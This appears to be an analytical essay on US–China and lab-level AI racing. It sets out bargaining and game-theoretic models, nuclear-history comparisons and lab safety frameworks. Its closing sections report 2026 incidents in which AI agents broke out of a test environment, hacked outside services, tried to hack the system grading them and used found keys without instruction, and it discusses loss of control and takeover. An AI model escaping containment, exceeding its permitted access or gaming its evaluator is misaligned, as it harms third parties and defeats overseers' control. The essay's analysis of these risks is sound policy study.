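Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning all of it and loses 10 in the fighting, so each expects 40. Both would do better to split it 45 to 55. Now suppose the state with 55 is growing stronger. If its chance of winning a war next year will be 60%, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it will keep the bargain. If its chance will be 90%, it can expect 80, and it will be tempted to break the bargain. The other state can foresee this, and it expects 40 from war now but nothing from war next year, so it has a reason to attack now. The stronger state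 may sincerely promise to respect the split, but nobody can enforce that promise later.

In this example, a modest shift in power does not lead to war, but a large and sudden one does. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, because its holder could expect to take nearly all of the 100 while losing almost nothing. A government that thought its rival was about to gain such an advantage would want to stop the rival or gain the advantage first.

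### Why AI may make both problems worse

Governments can't count AI capability by satellite as they can planes and missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the available tests as imprecise and often off target, so the two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and in a crisis each might believe it would win. One might also be wrong because hackers had already broken into its systems undetected.

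Governments have made serious mistakes even about weapons that are easy to count. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recall the American fear of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. In 1961, Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, while the United States had 40. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so fear of a Soviet lead cannot explain the whole build-up.

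AI may also shift power faster than earlier weapons did. An army takes years to build, which gives rivals time to respond. If AI systems take over AI research, a lead of a few months could become much larger before rivals can react. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage depends on such a leap. If capability grew gradually, rivals would keep pace or interfere in time.

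Speed also changes the value of waiting. *The Suicide Region* starts from the puzzle that the United States and China are accelerating, even though investment theory predicts that people will delay when an outcome is very uncertain. Waiting is valuable only while the opportunity stays open, and a rival that moves first may close it.

The remaining difference is how much the winner would gain. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it could stop that power from retaliating. It might do so by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by intercepting every missile fired. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that Fearon, in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear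 forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, AI would not cause the sudden shift in power that his own theory treats as most dangerous. But a state that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may still be quick to fire in a crisis.

Advanced AI could also ease the commitment problem by monitoring arms agreements or giving governments new ways to bind themselves to a promise. Such systems might prevent the race if they were available early enough, but the most capable ones would arrive only near its end.

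### A two-state example

A small calculation makes it possible to see how much depends on the danger of a disaster. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 6. A disaster costs both states 50 and leaves no prize for anyone. Its chance is *d* if both race and half of that if only one does. A state that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, and two racing states have equal chances. The expected payoffs to one state are:

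- Both hold back: 6
- It races alone: 10 × (1 − *d*/2) − 50 × *d*/2 = 10 − 30*d*
- It holds back alone: 0 × (1 − *d*/2) − 50 × *d*/2 = −25*d*
- Both race: 5 × (1 − *d*) − 50 × *d* = 5 − 55*d*

| Chance of disaster if both race (*d*) | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 | 7 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.14 | 6 | 5.8 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 4 | −5 | −6 |

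When *d* is 0.10, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and −0.5 instead of −2.5 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get −0.5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone to hold back does not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

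At 0.14 the situation becomes Rousseau's stag hunt. A state that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to do the same, since 6 is better than 5.8. If it expects the rival to race, it prefers to race too. Let *q* be its confidence that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then the better choice if

*q* > 5 − 30*d*

which means that the state has to be more than 80% confident. If *d* rises to 0.16, it needs only 20%.

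At 0.20, a state does better to hold back whatever its rival does. If the rival races, the state loses 5 by holding back and 6 by joining in, because joining in doubles the danger.

The game changes when *d* reaches about 0.133 and again at about 0.167, so a little over three percentage points separate a race that continues despite any promises from a situation in which both sides hold back without them. These figures are invented, and others would give a wider or narrower gap, but AI experts disagree about the danger by far more than three points. Which game leaders are playing therefore depends on what they believe about *d*.

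The leaders' beliefs about each other matter too. Suppose an American president puts *d* at 0.14 and China's leader puts it at 0.10. The Chinese leader races whatever the president does, so the president also races, although he would have held back if the Chinese leader had shared his view. He would also race if he wrongly thought the Chinese leader put *d* at 0.10. So even in an example with no companies, voters or lobbyists, the outcome depends on what individual leaders believe.

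### Formal models of races between states

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse a similar choice between two identical countries. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk. A country that does not accelerate has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating one that does. Accelerating is the better choice in all cases if

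(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

With *A* at 10, *B* at 0 and *x* at 0.2, the left side is 3. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the cost of the added risk is 2, and a stag hunt if it is 4. However large *c* becomes, restraint is never the better choice regardless of what the other country does, because one accelerating country already imposes the whole cost on both, and the other avoids none of it by holding back. In the worked example above, by contrast, the second racer adds danger of its own, which makes one-sided restraint possible. A government therefore has less reason to hold back alone if it thinks a single reckless project is enough to doom everyone than if it thinks each project adds to the risk.

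Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in each round whether to accelerate, until AGI arrives. Suppose a country that has accelerated alone is better off by 1 in the round when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint lasts as long as the slower course brings at least 0.11 more in each earlier round. If the chance is 50%, the slower course has to bring at least 1 more. Countries that cooperated while AGI seemed distant can therefore stop cooperating when they believe it is close.

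Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want to race and try to show that these lead to the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would defeat any army, losing control of it would be fatal to the state that built it. The sudden leap needed for a decisive advantage would also leave little time to develop methods of control. They argue that, on these assumptions, both states should prefer mutual restraint and therefore face a "trust dilemma" (another name for the stag hunt) rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

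The trust dilemma is a more hopeful diagnosis, but how hopeful depends on the numbers. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival nothing. A state then needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. In the worked example with *d* at 0.14, it needs to be 80% confident. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. An American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. Their argument for restraint therefore depends on an arrangement that makes the Chinese project much less likely, and they think verification could provide one.

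A more detailed model comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Each of two states either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which is safe with probability *s* if it wins. They set *s* at 0.85. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all). *L* is a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. *C* is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, measured against a safe win worth 1, and σ is the amount of luck in who wins. A state pauses if its rival pauses when

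*C* ≥ *W* × *L* × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) / (1 − *s*) − 1

and it pauses even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ *s* × *W* × *L* × (e^((1 − *s*)/σ) − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1

For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with σ at 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both leaders race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, both pause even without trust.

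If one state instead has a 90% chance of winning and everything else stays the same, with *C* at 4, the leading state pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. Evenly matched states with the same beliefs would have to trust each other to pause. But at a *C* of 2, the leading state pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Here the relative position of the two states changes the result even though nobody's character changes, as the system-level explanation requires.

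Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each state's own interest, and that leaders are coming to see the danger as greater. Their evidence for this trend is weaker than their model, and consists largely of open letters, opinion polls and official steps such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches the compatible but more cautious conclusion that accumulating risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

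### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues study how states' knowledge of each other affects the way they balance safety against speed. They add luck to the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the best performer always wins. A parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. Suppose a state can gain a lead of 0.1 by cutting its safety level by ten percentage points. If *m* is 1, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%. If *m* is 10, its chance rises to 73%, and if *m* is 50, to over 99%. States are tempted to cut safety only when doing so gives them a real advantage, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

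Roussel and colleagues find the same effect. Doubling σ, the amount of luck in their model, lowers their thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, so states pause more readily. They interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their equations, so σ measures doubt about who will win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. American, German and Soviet scientists published important results on nuclear fission when nobody knew whether a bomb was practical. Estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the path was clear enough for the US government to forecast how long the work would take, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project took up 0.4% of the country's economic output. Fear of Germany drove much of this effort, and Albert Einstein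 later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. If AI has reached a similar stage, in which governments think enough chips and electricity will bring success, then decisiveness has risen and we would expect safety to be suffering.

The effect of information also depends on decisiveness. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, and cut corners when they learn they are close. In one of the paper's examples, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. The 2013 model's warning about knowing too much therefore applies to races that small leads nearly decide. The danger also grows if the losing state's tests can cause a disaster, because each state then bears the consequences of the other's carelessness whether it wins or not. This fits AI well, since the follower's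 experiments can go wrong just as the leader's can.

Models differ on whether a close race is the most dangerous kind. In the public-information version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states take the greatest risks when they are level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can wait until they understand a technology better, but a hostile follower within reach of the leader may gamble on a risky version. The shared danger then falls if the follower catches up. A follower that is far behind, or not very hostile, holds back until it has caught up. If this model is right, American policies that keep China slightly behind could be more dangerous than either a tie or a very long lead. The paper also finds that the benefit of making a technology safer can be partly offset because states respond by using it more boldly.

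### Subjection, war and sabotage

Advocates of racing most fear that a hostile state will win. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, so democracies must reach it first to survive. He wants the United States to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to make the technology safe.

Even if people can control what they build, his plan requires China to watch the American lead grow without attacking, which the commitment problem makes doubtful. Katzke and Futerman see only three situations in which China might hold back. It might not have realised what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. It might not know how far the American project had got, though spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, and this project would need enormous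 data centres that would be hard to hide. Or it might think that it could still win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have enough of a lead to take extra time for safety.

A state that is behind might attack without nuclear weapons, using cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

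*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that governments would attack a rival's AI programme. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and an attack might fail to destroy the programme. Both leading countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war with the other over research that looks harmless. These doubts are much weaker once a rival's AI is visibly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

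War could also begin by mistake. States that fear being too slow may let AI make more military decisions, and a weaker nuclear state may be tempted to automate the decision to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of attack can create stability. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly interfering with a model's training and go as far as bombing data centres. If every government expects this, none should try to gain dominance through AI.

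The comparison between sabotage and nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state planning sabotage has to act before the breakthrough, based on guesses about a capability that is hard to measure. If it waits too long, it can no longer act, and if it acts on a false alarm, it may start the war it wanted to avoid. Sabotage could still delay a reckless project, but it works as a deterrent only if both governments know roughly what will provoke it.

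The third danger in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, after defeat and war, is that humans lose control of the AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the reasoning that could lead there to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who would rather risk extinction than lose to a rival may accept a double-digit chance of losing control. By contrast, when scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, these two views differ in *C*, and the international system does not determine which one a leader takes. Rivalry between states explains the haste that makes losing control more likely, but the danger would exist without a rival if nobody knew how to control the AI.

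Katzke and Futerman add that the few people who control the winning country's superintelligence could seize power at home, so a democracy that wins the race might not remain a democracy.

### If anarchy is constant, why do races come and go?

Anarchy is constant, so it cannot explain by itself why this race began when it did. But in the formal models, even with anarchy unchanged, racing can become more attractive to the same two governments if the gap between them narrows, the path to success becomes clearer, or they expect the technology to arrive sooner. All three conditions have plausibly changed since 2017.

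Britain is a harder case for this argument. No higher authority could enforce a bargain between the United States and Britain, yet neither seems to fear conquest by the other's AI. The United States and China are hostile to each other, and the formal models assume a level of hostility without explaining it. Emery-Xu and colleagues call it enmity, and Roussel and colleagues include it in the winner's advantage. Some hostility comes from the distribution of power, because a weak rival is less frightening than a strong one. But much of it comes from differences in government and from what each side's leaders say about the other. The claim that states would race whoever led them therefore applies only to states that already distrust each other.

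Some evidence also suggests that the two governments feel less pressure than the theory predicts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that there is less secrecy and technology control in AI than there was in the nuclear arms race. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the dominant aim in Washington was still a general technological advantage over China, rather than superintelligence as such. Defenders of the system-level explanation can reply that governments have been slow to understand the technology. That may be true, but if states respond to danger only once their leaders notice it, the explanation has to include a larger role for those leaders.

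### Does the race have a finish line?

A contest for a decisive advantage needs a point at which somebody has won. Critics reply that AI may be more like electricity, which benefited the countries that put it to use rather than whichever had the best generator at a given time. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spread gradually through economies, the leading developer might gain no decisive advantage. Followers could also steal or copy the leader's work, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that being second might even be an advantage.

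Without a finish line, the pressure to race would be much weaker. If the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model falls from 1 to 0.1, evenly matched states pause whatever their rival does, even if they lose nothing in a disaster beyond the prize. States in the model can choose only between a reckless race and a complete pause, so the result doesn't show that real states would stop competing. They would probably keep competing over AI much as they do over other industries, but with less reason to accept a risk of catastrophe.

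An open-ended contest also makes cooperation easier. If players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, and therefore neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If they don't know when the game will end, each can punish the other for cheating, and patient players may cooperate throughout. A visible finish line rules this out because the winner need not fear punishment afterwards.

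The most plausible finish line in the AI race is AI that automates its own research, but nobody knows whether it would improve fast enough to create a decisive lead over rivals. Governments may race towards a finish line even if none exists. Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" suggests that he believes in one. Yet he also decided to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which would be odd if he expected the winner to control the loser.

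## Do different leaders act differently in the same position?

The best evidence about whether leaders matter comes from cases where one leader replaces another while the rival, the technology and the institutions stay much the same. Nuclear history has several such cases, but the AI industry has one that is well documented, and it lasted five days. For the labs, it is more useful to compare how different chief executives responded to the same events in 2026.

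### The Manhattan Project after the German threat disappeared

The fear of a German bomb that had driven the Manhattan Project lost its basis in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission captured the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near having one. He later recalled that when he told an officer, with relief, that the United States would not need to use its own bomb, the officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

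Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Almost no one else did. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious to see whether the theory was right, and some hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat wrote this four decades later, but if he remembered correctly, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival before Rotblat learned that Germany had given up.

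The president also changed when Franklin Roosevelt, who had started the project, died on 12 April 1945. Harry Truman had known almost nothing about it and received his first full briefing on 25 April. Germany, the enemy Roosevelt had started the project against, surrendered on 8 May. The work continued despite both changes, and the project's scientists tested a bomb in July.

This is weaker evidence that leaders don't matter than it looks, because Truman may have agreed with Roosevelt. He had also inherited a war with Japan and a programme that had cost about $2 billion. James Byrnes, one of Roosevelt's senior officials, had warned in March that Congress would investigate relentlessly if so much money produced nothing. The case does show that a programme can continue for different reasons from those that started it. OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from controlling AI, but if Google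 left the race today, OpenAI would still have the same investors, staff and other competitors.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

Four years later, Truman had to decide whether to start a new weapon, instead of whether to finish one already in development. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began to argue about a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

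The government's main scientific advisers on atomic energy, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met in October, and all eight members present opposed a crash programme. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because American instruments would probably detect a Soviet test and the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

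On 31 January 1950 three officials brought Truman their recommendation on the hydrogen bomb. One of them, David Lilienthal, tried to explain his objections. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When the officials said yes, he replied that the United States then had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, Truman approved an urgent programme.

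Truman and the scientists faced the same rival and reached opposite conclusions, so the rivalry alone did not determine the answer. But their positions differed, because Truman had to deal with the military chiefs and with Senator Brien McMahon, whose committee oversaw atomic energy and wanted the bomb. A more realistic test of whether another president would have acted differently is to imagine Thomas Dewey, whom Truman had narrowly beaten in 1948, in his place rather than Oppenheimer. Dewey would have heard from the same generals and senators, and he probably would not have refused them.

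Two later judgements suggest that Truman still had more choice than he thought. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and gone ahead. Herbert York, a former American weapons scientist, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited, because its large atomic bombs would have deterred an attack while it caught up. Both can be right, since restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme but might have done the United States very little harm.

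The same reasoning recurs in the AI race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Even if he is right about China, whether an American pause would be disastrous depends on how much China gains in the meantime, a question Truman's meeting did not cover.

### Gorbachev and the Soviet economy

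The Soviet Union had four leaders in 28 months. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev took over. During that time, Ronald Reagan remained the American president and neither country answered to a higher authority.

Andropov's negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in 1983. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests within five months of taking office and did not resume them for about a year and a half, although the United States kept testing. In 1987 he signed the INF Treaty, which abolished the medium-range missiles covered by the earlier talks. A year later he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

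The main rival explanation is economic decline. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the Cold War. Growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and the armed forces consumed a far larger share of output than in the United States. The country was also cut off from the international production networks that were making its rivals richer. On this view, any sensible leader would have looked for a way to end the rivalry.

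Gorbachev's three predecessors could see the Soviet economy's decline as clearly as he could, and they continued the arms race even though decline made it more painful. By most estimates, Soviet military spending kept rising until about 1988, so Gorbachev made many of his concessions before he saved any money. A declining power can also become more stubborn, because it has less to bargain with every year. The economy probably made some retreat likely by the end of the century, while Gorbachev was the reason it came in the 1980s and was peaceful.

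Gorbachev's colleagues in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, chose him partly because they knew the economy needed reform, so Soviet decline also influenced who led the country. They did not expect him to go so far. Once in office, he had powers that few AI lab leaders have. In May 1987, a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss his defence minister and many other officers. An American chief executive who wanted to change course so sharply would have to persuade investors and staff who can leave.

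### Why so few states built nuclear weapons

These three cases are famous partly because they are dramatic, so they may be unrepresentative. Comparative studies also include countries that could have built a bomb and didn't. Several dozen states have had the industrial capacity to build one, but only nine have nuclear weapons today. If anarchy and insecurity were enough to make a state build them, many more states should have them.

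The political scientist Scott Sagan described three explanations in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). In the security model, states build the bomb in response to a threat. In the domestic politics model, they build it because it benefits scientists, officers or politicians, who use the threat as a justification. In the norms model, they build it or give it up because of what it symbolises, such as the status of a great power. Sagan warned that the security model is easy to confirm in hindsight, since almost any state that built a bomb can be said to have had an enemy. His best counterexample is India, which waited ten years after China's 1964 test before testing its own device, and did so when the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, was in political trouble at home.

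In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans analysed speeches by the leaders of Argentina, Australia, France and India to measure how they saw their countries. He found that the decision to build the bomb came from a rare type of leader he called the oppositional nationalist, who combines fear of an outside enemy with great confidence in what the nation can do. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, for instance, ordered nuclear tests within two months of becoming India's prime minister in 1998, although India had been able to test for decades. His case is weaker evidence for the effect of individual leaders than it first appears. An earlier prime minister had prepared a test in 1995 and called it off when American satellites spotted the preparations, and Vajpayee's party had promised voters nuclear weapons.

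Hymans's type fits the founders of the AI labs well. Musk, Altman and Amodei all feared that someone else would control AI and were confident that they could handle it better. On Hymans's account, fear alone would have led people to look for protection, and those who were only confident would have felt no urgency.

In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen compared nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East and attributed the difference between the regions' nuclear policies to their ruling coalitions. Leaders who relied on exports and foreign investment, as in South Korea and Taiwan, gave up their nuclear programmes because the bomb would have frightened off their trading partners. Leaders who relied on state industries and nationalism, as in Iraq and Libya, had less to lose by pursuing it. A fair objection is that the United States protected South Korea and Taiwan and threatened to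 withdraw that protection if they continued their programmes.

Solingen's explanation of nuclear restraint implies the opposite for AI. Nuclear weapons don't produce economic growth, so leaders who wanted growth had a reason to forgo them. Advanced AI is expected to bring both growth and power, so the coalition that once restrained nuclear programmes is among the keenest supporters of AI.

The three studies agree that states with similar enemies behaved differently, but this finding covers only the decision to start a nuclear weapons programme. Few states have ended their programmes once they had a working weapon, and South Africa is the only one that built its own bombs and then gave them up.

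### Five days without Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. According to press reports, they asked Amodei to replace him, but he declined. Two days after removing Altman, they appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video company Twitch. Shear had written in September that if AI development was at a speed of ten, the industry should slow to one or two.

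This case is a nearly perfect substitution test. The person in charge of the leading lab had said publicly that he wanted to slow AI down by 80% or more. Yet in his first public statement, he said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling the company's models. Before the staff revolt ended, the position had already limited what he was willing to propose.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the deal was in danger without Altman. He returned on 21 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

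There is only weak evidence that the episode was a defeat for safety, though it is often described as one. Shear said the directors had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the pace of development was not the reason either. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board. So the employees were not choosing between a fast company and a careful one. They were defending a popular chief executive, and the value of their own shares, against directors who would not explain their decision. A board with a clear safety reason and some evidence might have kept the support of more employees.

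### Safety frameworks grow alike

Frontier labs also have more lasting differences in the rules they write for themselves. Between 2023 and 2025 the main labs published safety frameworks, documents that list dangerous capabilities and the protections a model must have before it reaches them. If founders' values determined how a lab acts, one would expect the frameworks to stay different, especially on what the lab will do if a competitor takes fewer precautions.

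| Company | First framework | What it provided for if rivals were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | From 2023, looser rules in an extreme emergency; from October 2024, possibly weaker safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones; from February 2026, no pledge to pause alone |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | From April 2025, possible changes to its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
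| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | From 2025, adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |

Anthropic began with the strictest promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment. The company now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it would fall behind and safety would suffer.

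Semafor reports that an executive explained the change to TIME by saying that unilateral promises did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar doubts about slowing down alone. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the policy still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

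Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and the October 2024 version allowed for the possibility that a reckless rival might lead it to lower its safeguards. But people wanted a pledge to pause that would hold when competitors kept going, so one that lapses in that case defeats its purpose. OpenAI's clause required the company to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would limit a race to the bottom if OpenAI judged them honestly, but nobody else had the power to judge whether they were met.

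The founders still made some difference. Anthropic kept its pledge for 29 months, while xAI, whose founder had warned about AI longer than most, published only a draft framework in February 2025 and a final one that August. But the differences narrowed as competition became closer. Anthropic moved further towards its rivals than they did towards it on the point that would have disadvantaged it most.

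### An accident in July 2026

The events of summer 2026 come closer to an experiment. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. The models had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026).

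*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. The immediate damage was small, but observers called the incident the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long predicted. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He also reports similar but milder incidents at other companies, including his own.

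Every lab learned of this at about the same time, so their responses can be compared, though imperfectly, because the labs were not equally exposed. OpenAI had caused the incident, Anthropic had three smaller ones to explain, and Meta had none comparable. The labs may have acted differently for that reason as much as because their leaders differed.

### What each company did

OpenAI stopped the most dangerous work first. Its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company had also decided on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Many workloads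 involving Astra stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

In early September, about two weeks after that statement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the pause had evidently not delayed its next release for long. According to Axios, OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That same week, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at "maximum speed for much longer".

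Anthropic published its own account on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement.

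The public calls began on Saturday 12 September, when Amodei published his essay at ten in the morning, New York time. Berkowitz (2026) records in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, although he had not joined earlier calls from the industry for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12.30. At seven in the evening Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

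Zuckerberg disagreed. He argued that people will not want agents that disobey them, so companies already have a strong reason to align their models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its agent Muse over safety and security concerns without asking anybody else to wait. He also said that most of Meta's computing power would go to serving people rather than to AI that improves itself. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thinks companies should pause if their products prove unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

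Zuckerberg's argument leaves out harms to non-customers such as Hugging Face, which had not bought the agents that attacked it. But Meta's handling of Muse looks very similar to what OpenAI and Anthropic did, since each company delayed one product after finding a problem. If Zuckerberg's account of Meta's computing power is accurate, he rejects a slowdown while keeping most of that power out of the race to build self-improving AI. But Meta is behind in that race, so he may be presenting its weak position as a deliberate choice.

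Within two weeks of this public agreement between the heads of the leading labs, OpenAI had to act on its own again. Its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, and another in which they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. The agents do not appear to have disclosed anything secret, but OpenAI still paused training of its latest models on 25 September and said it expected to have to pause again.

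Four weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed frontier AI training. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had tightened security and barred its most advanced models from the internet during training.

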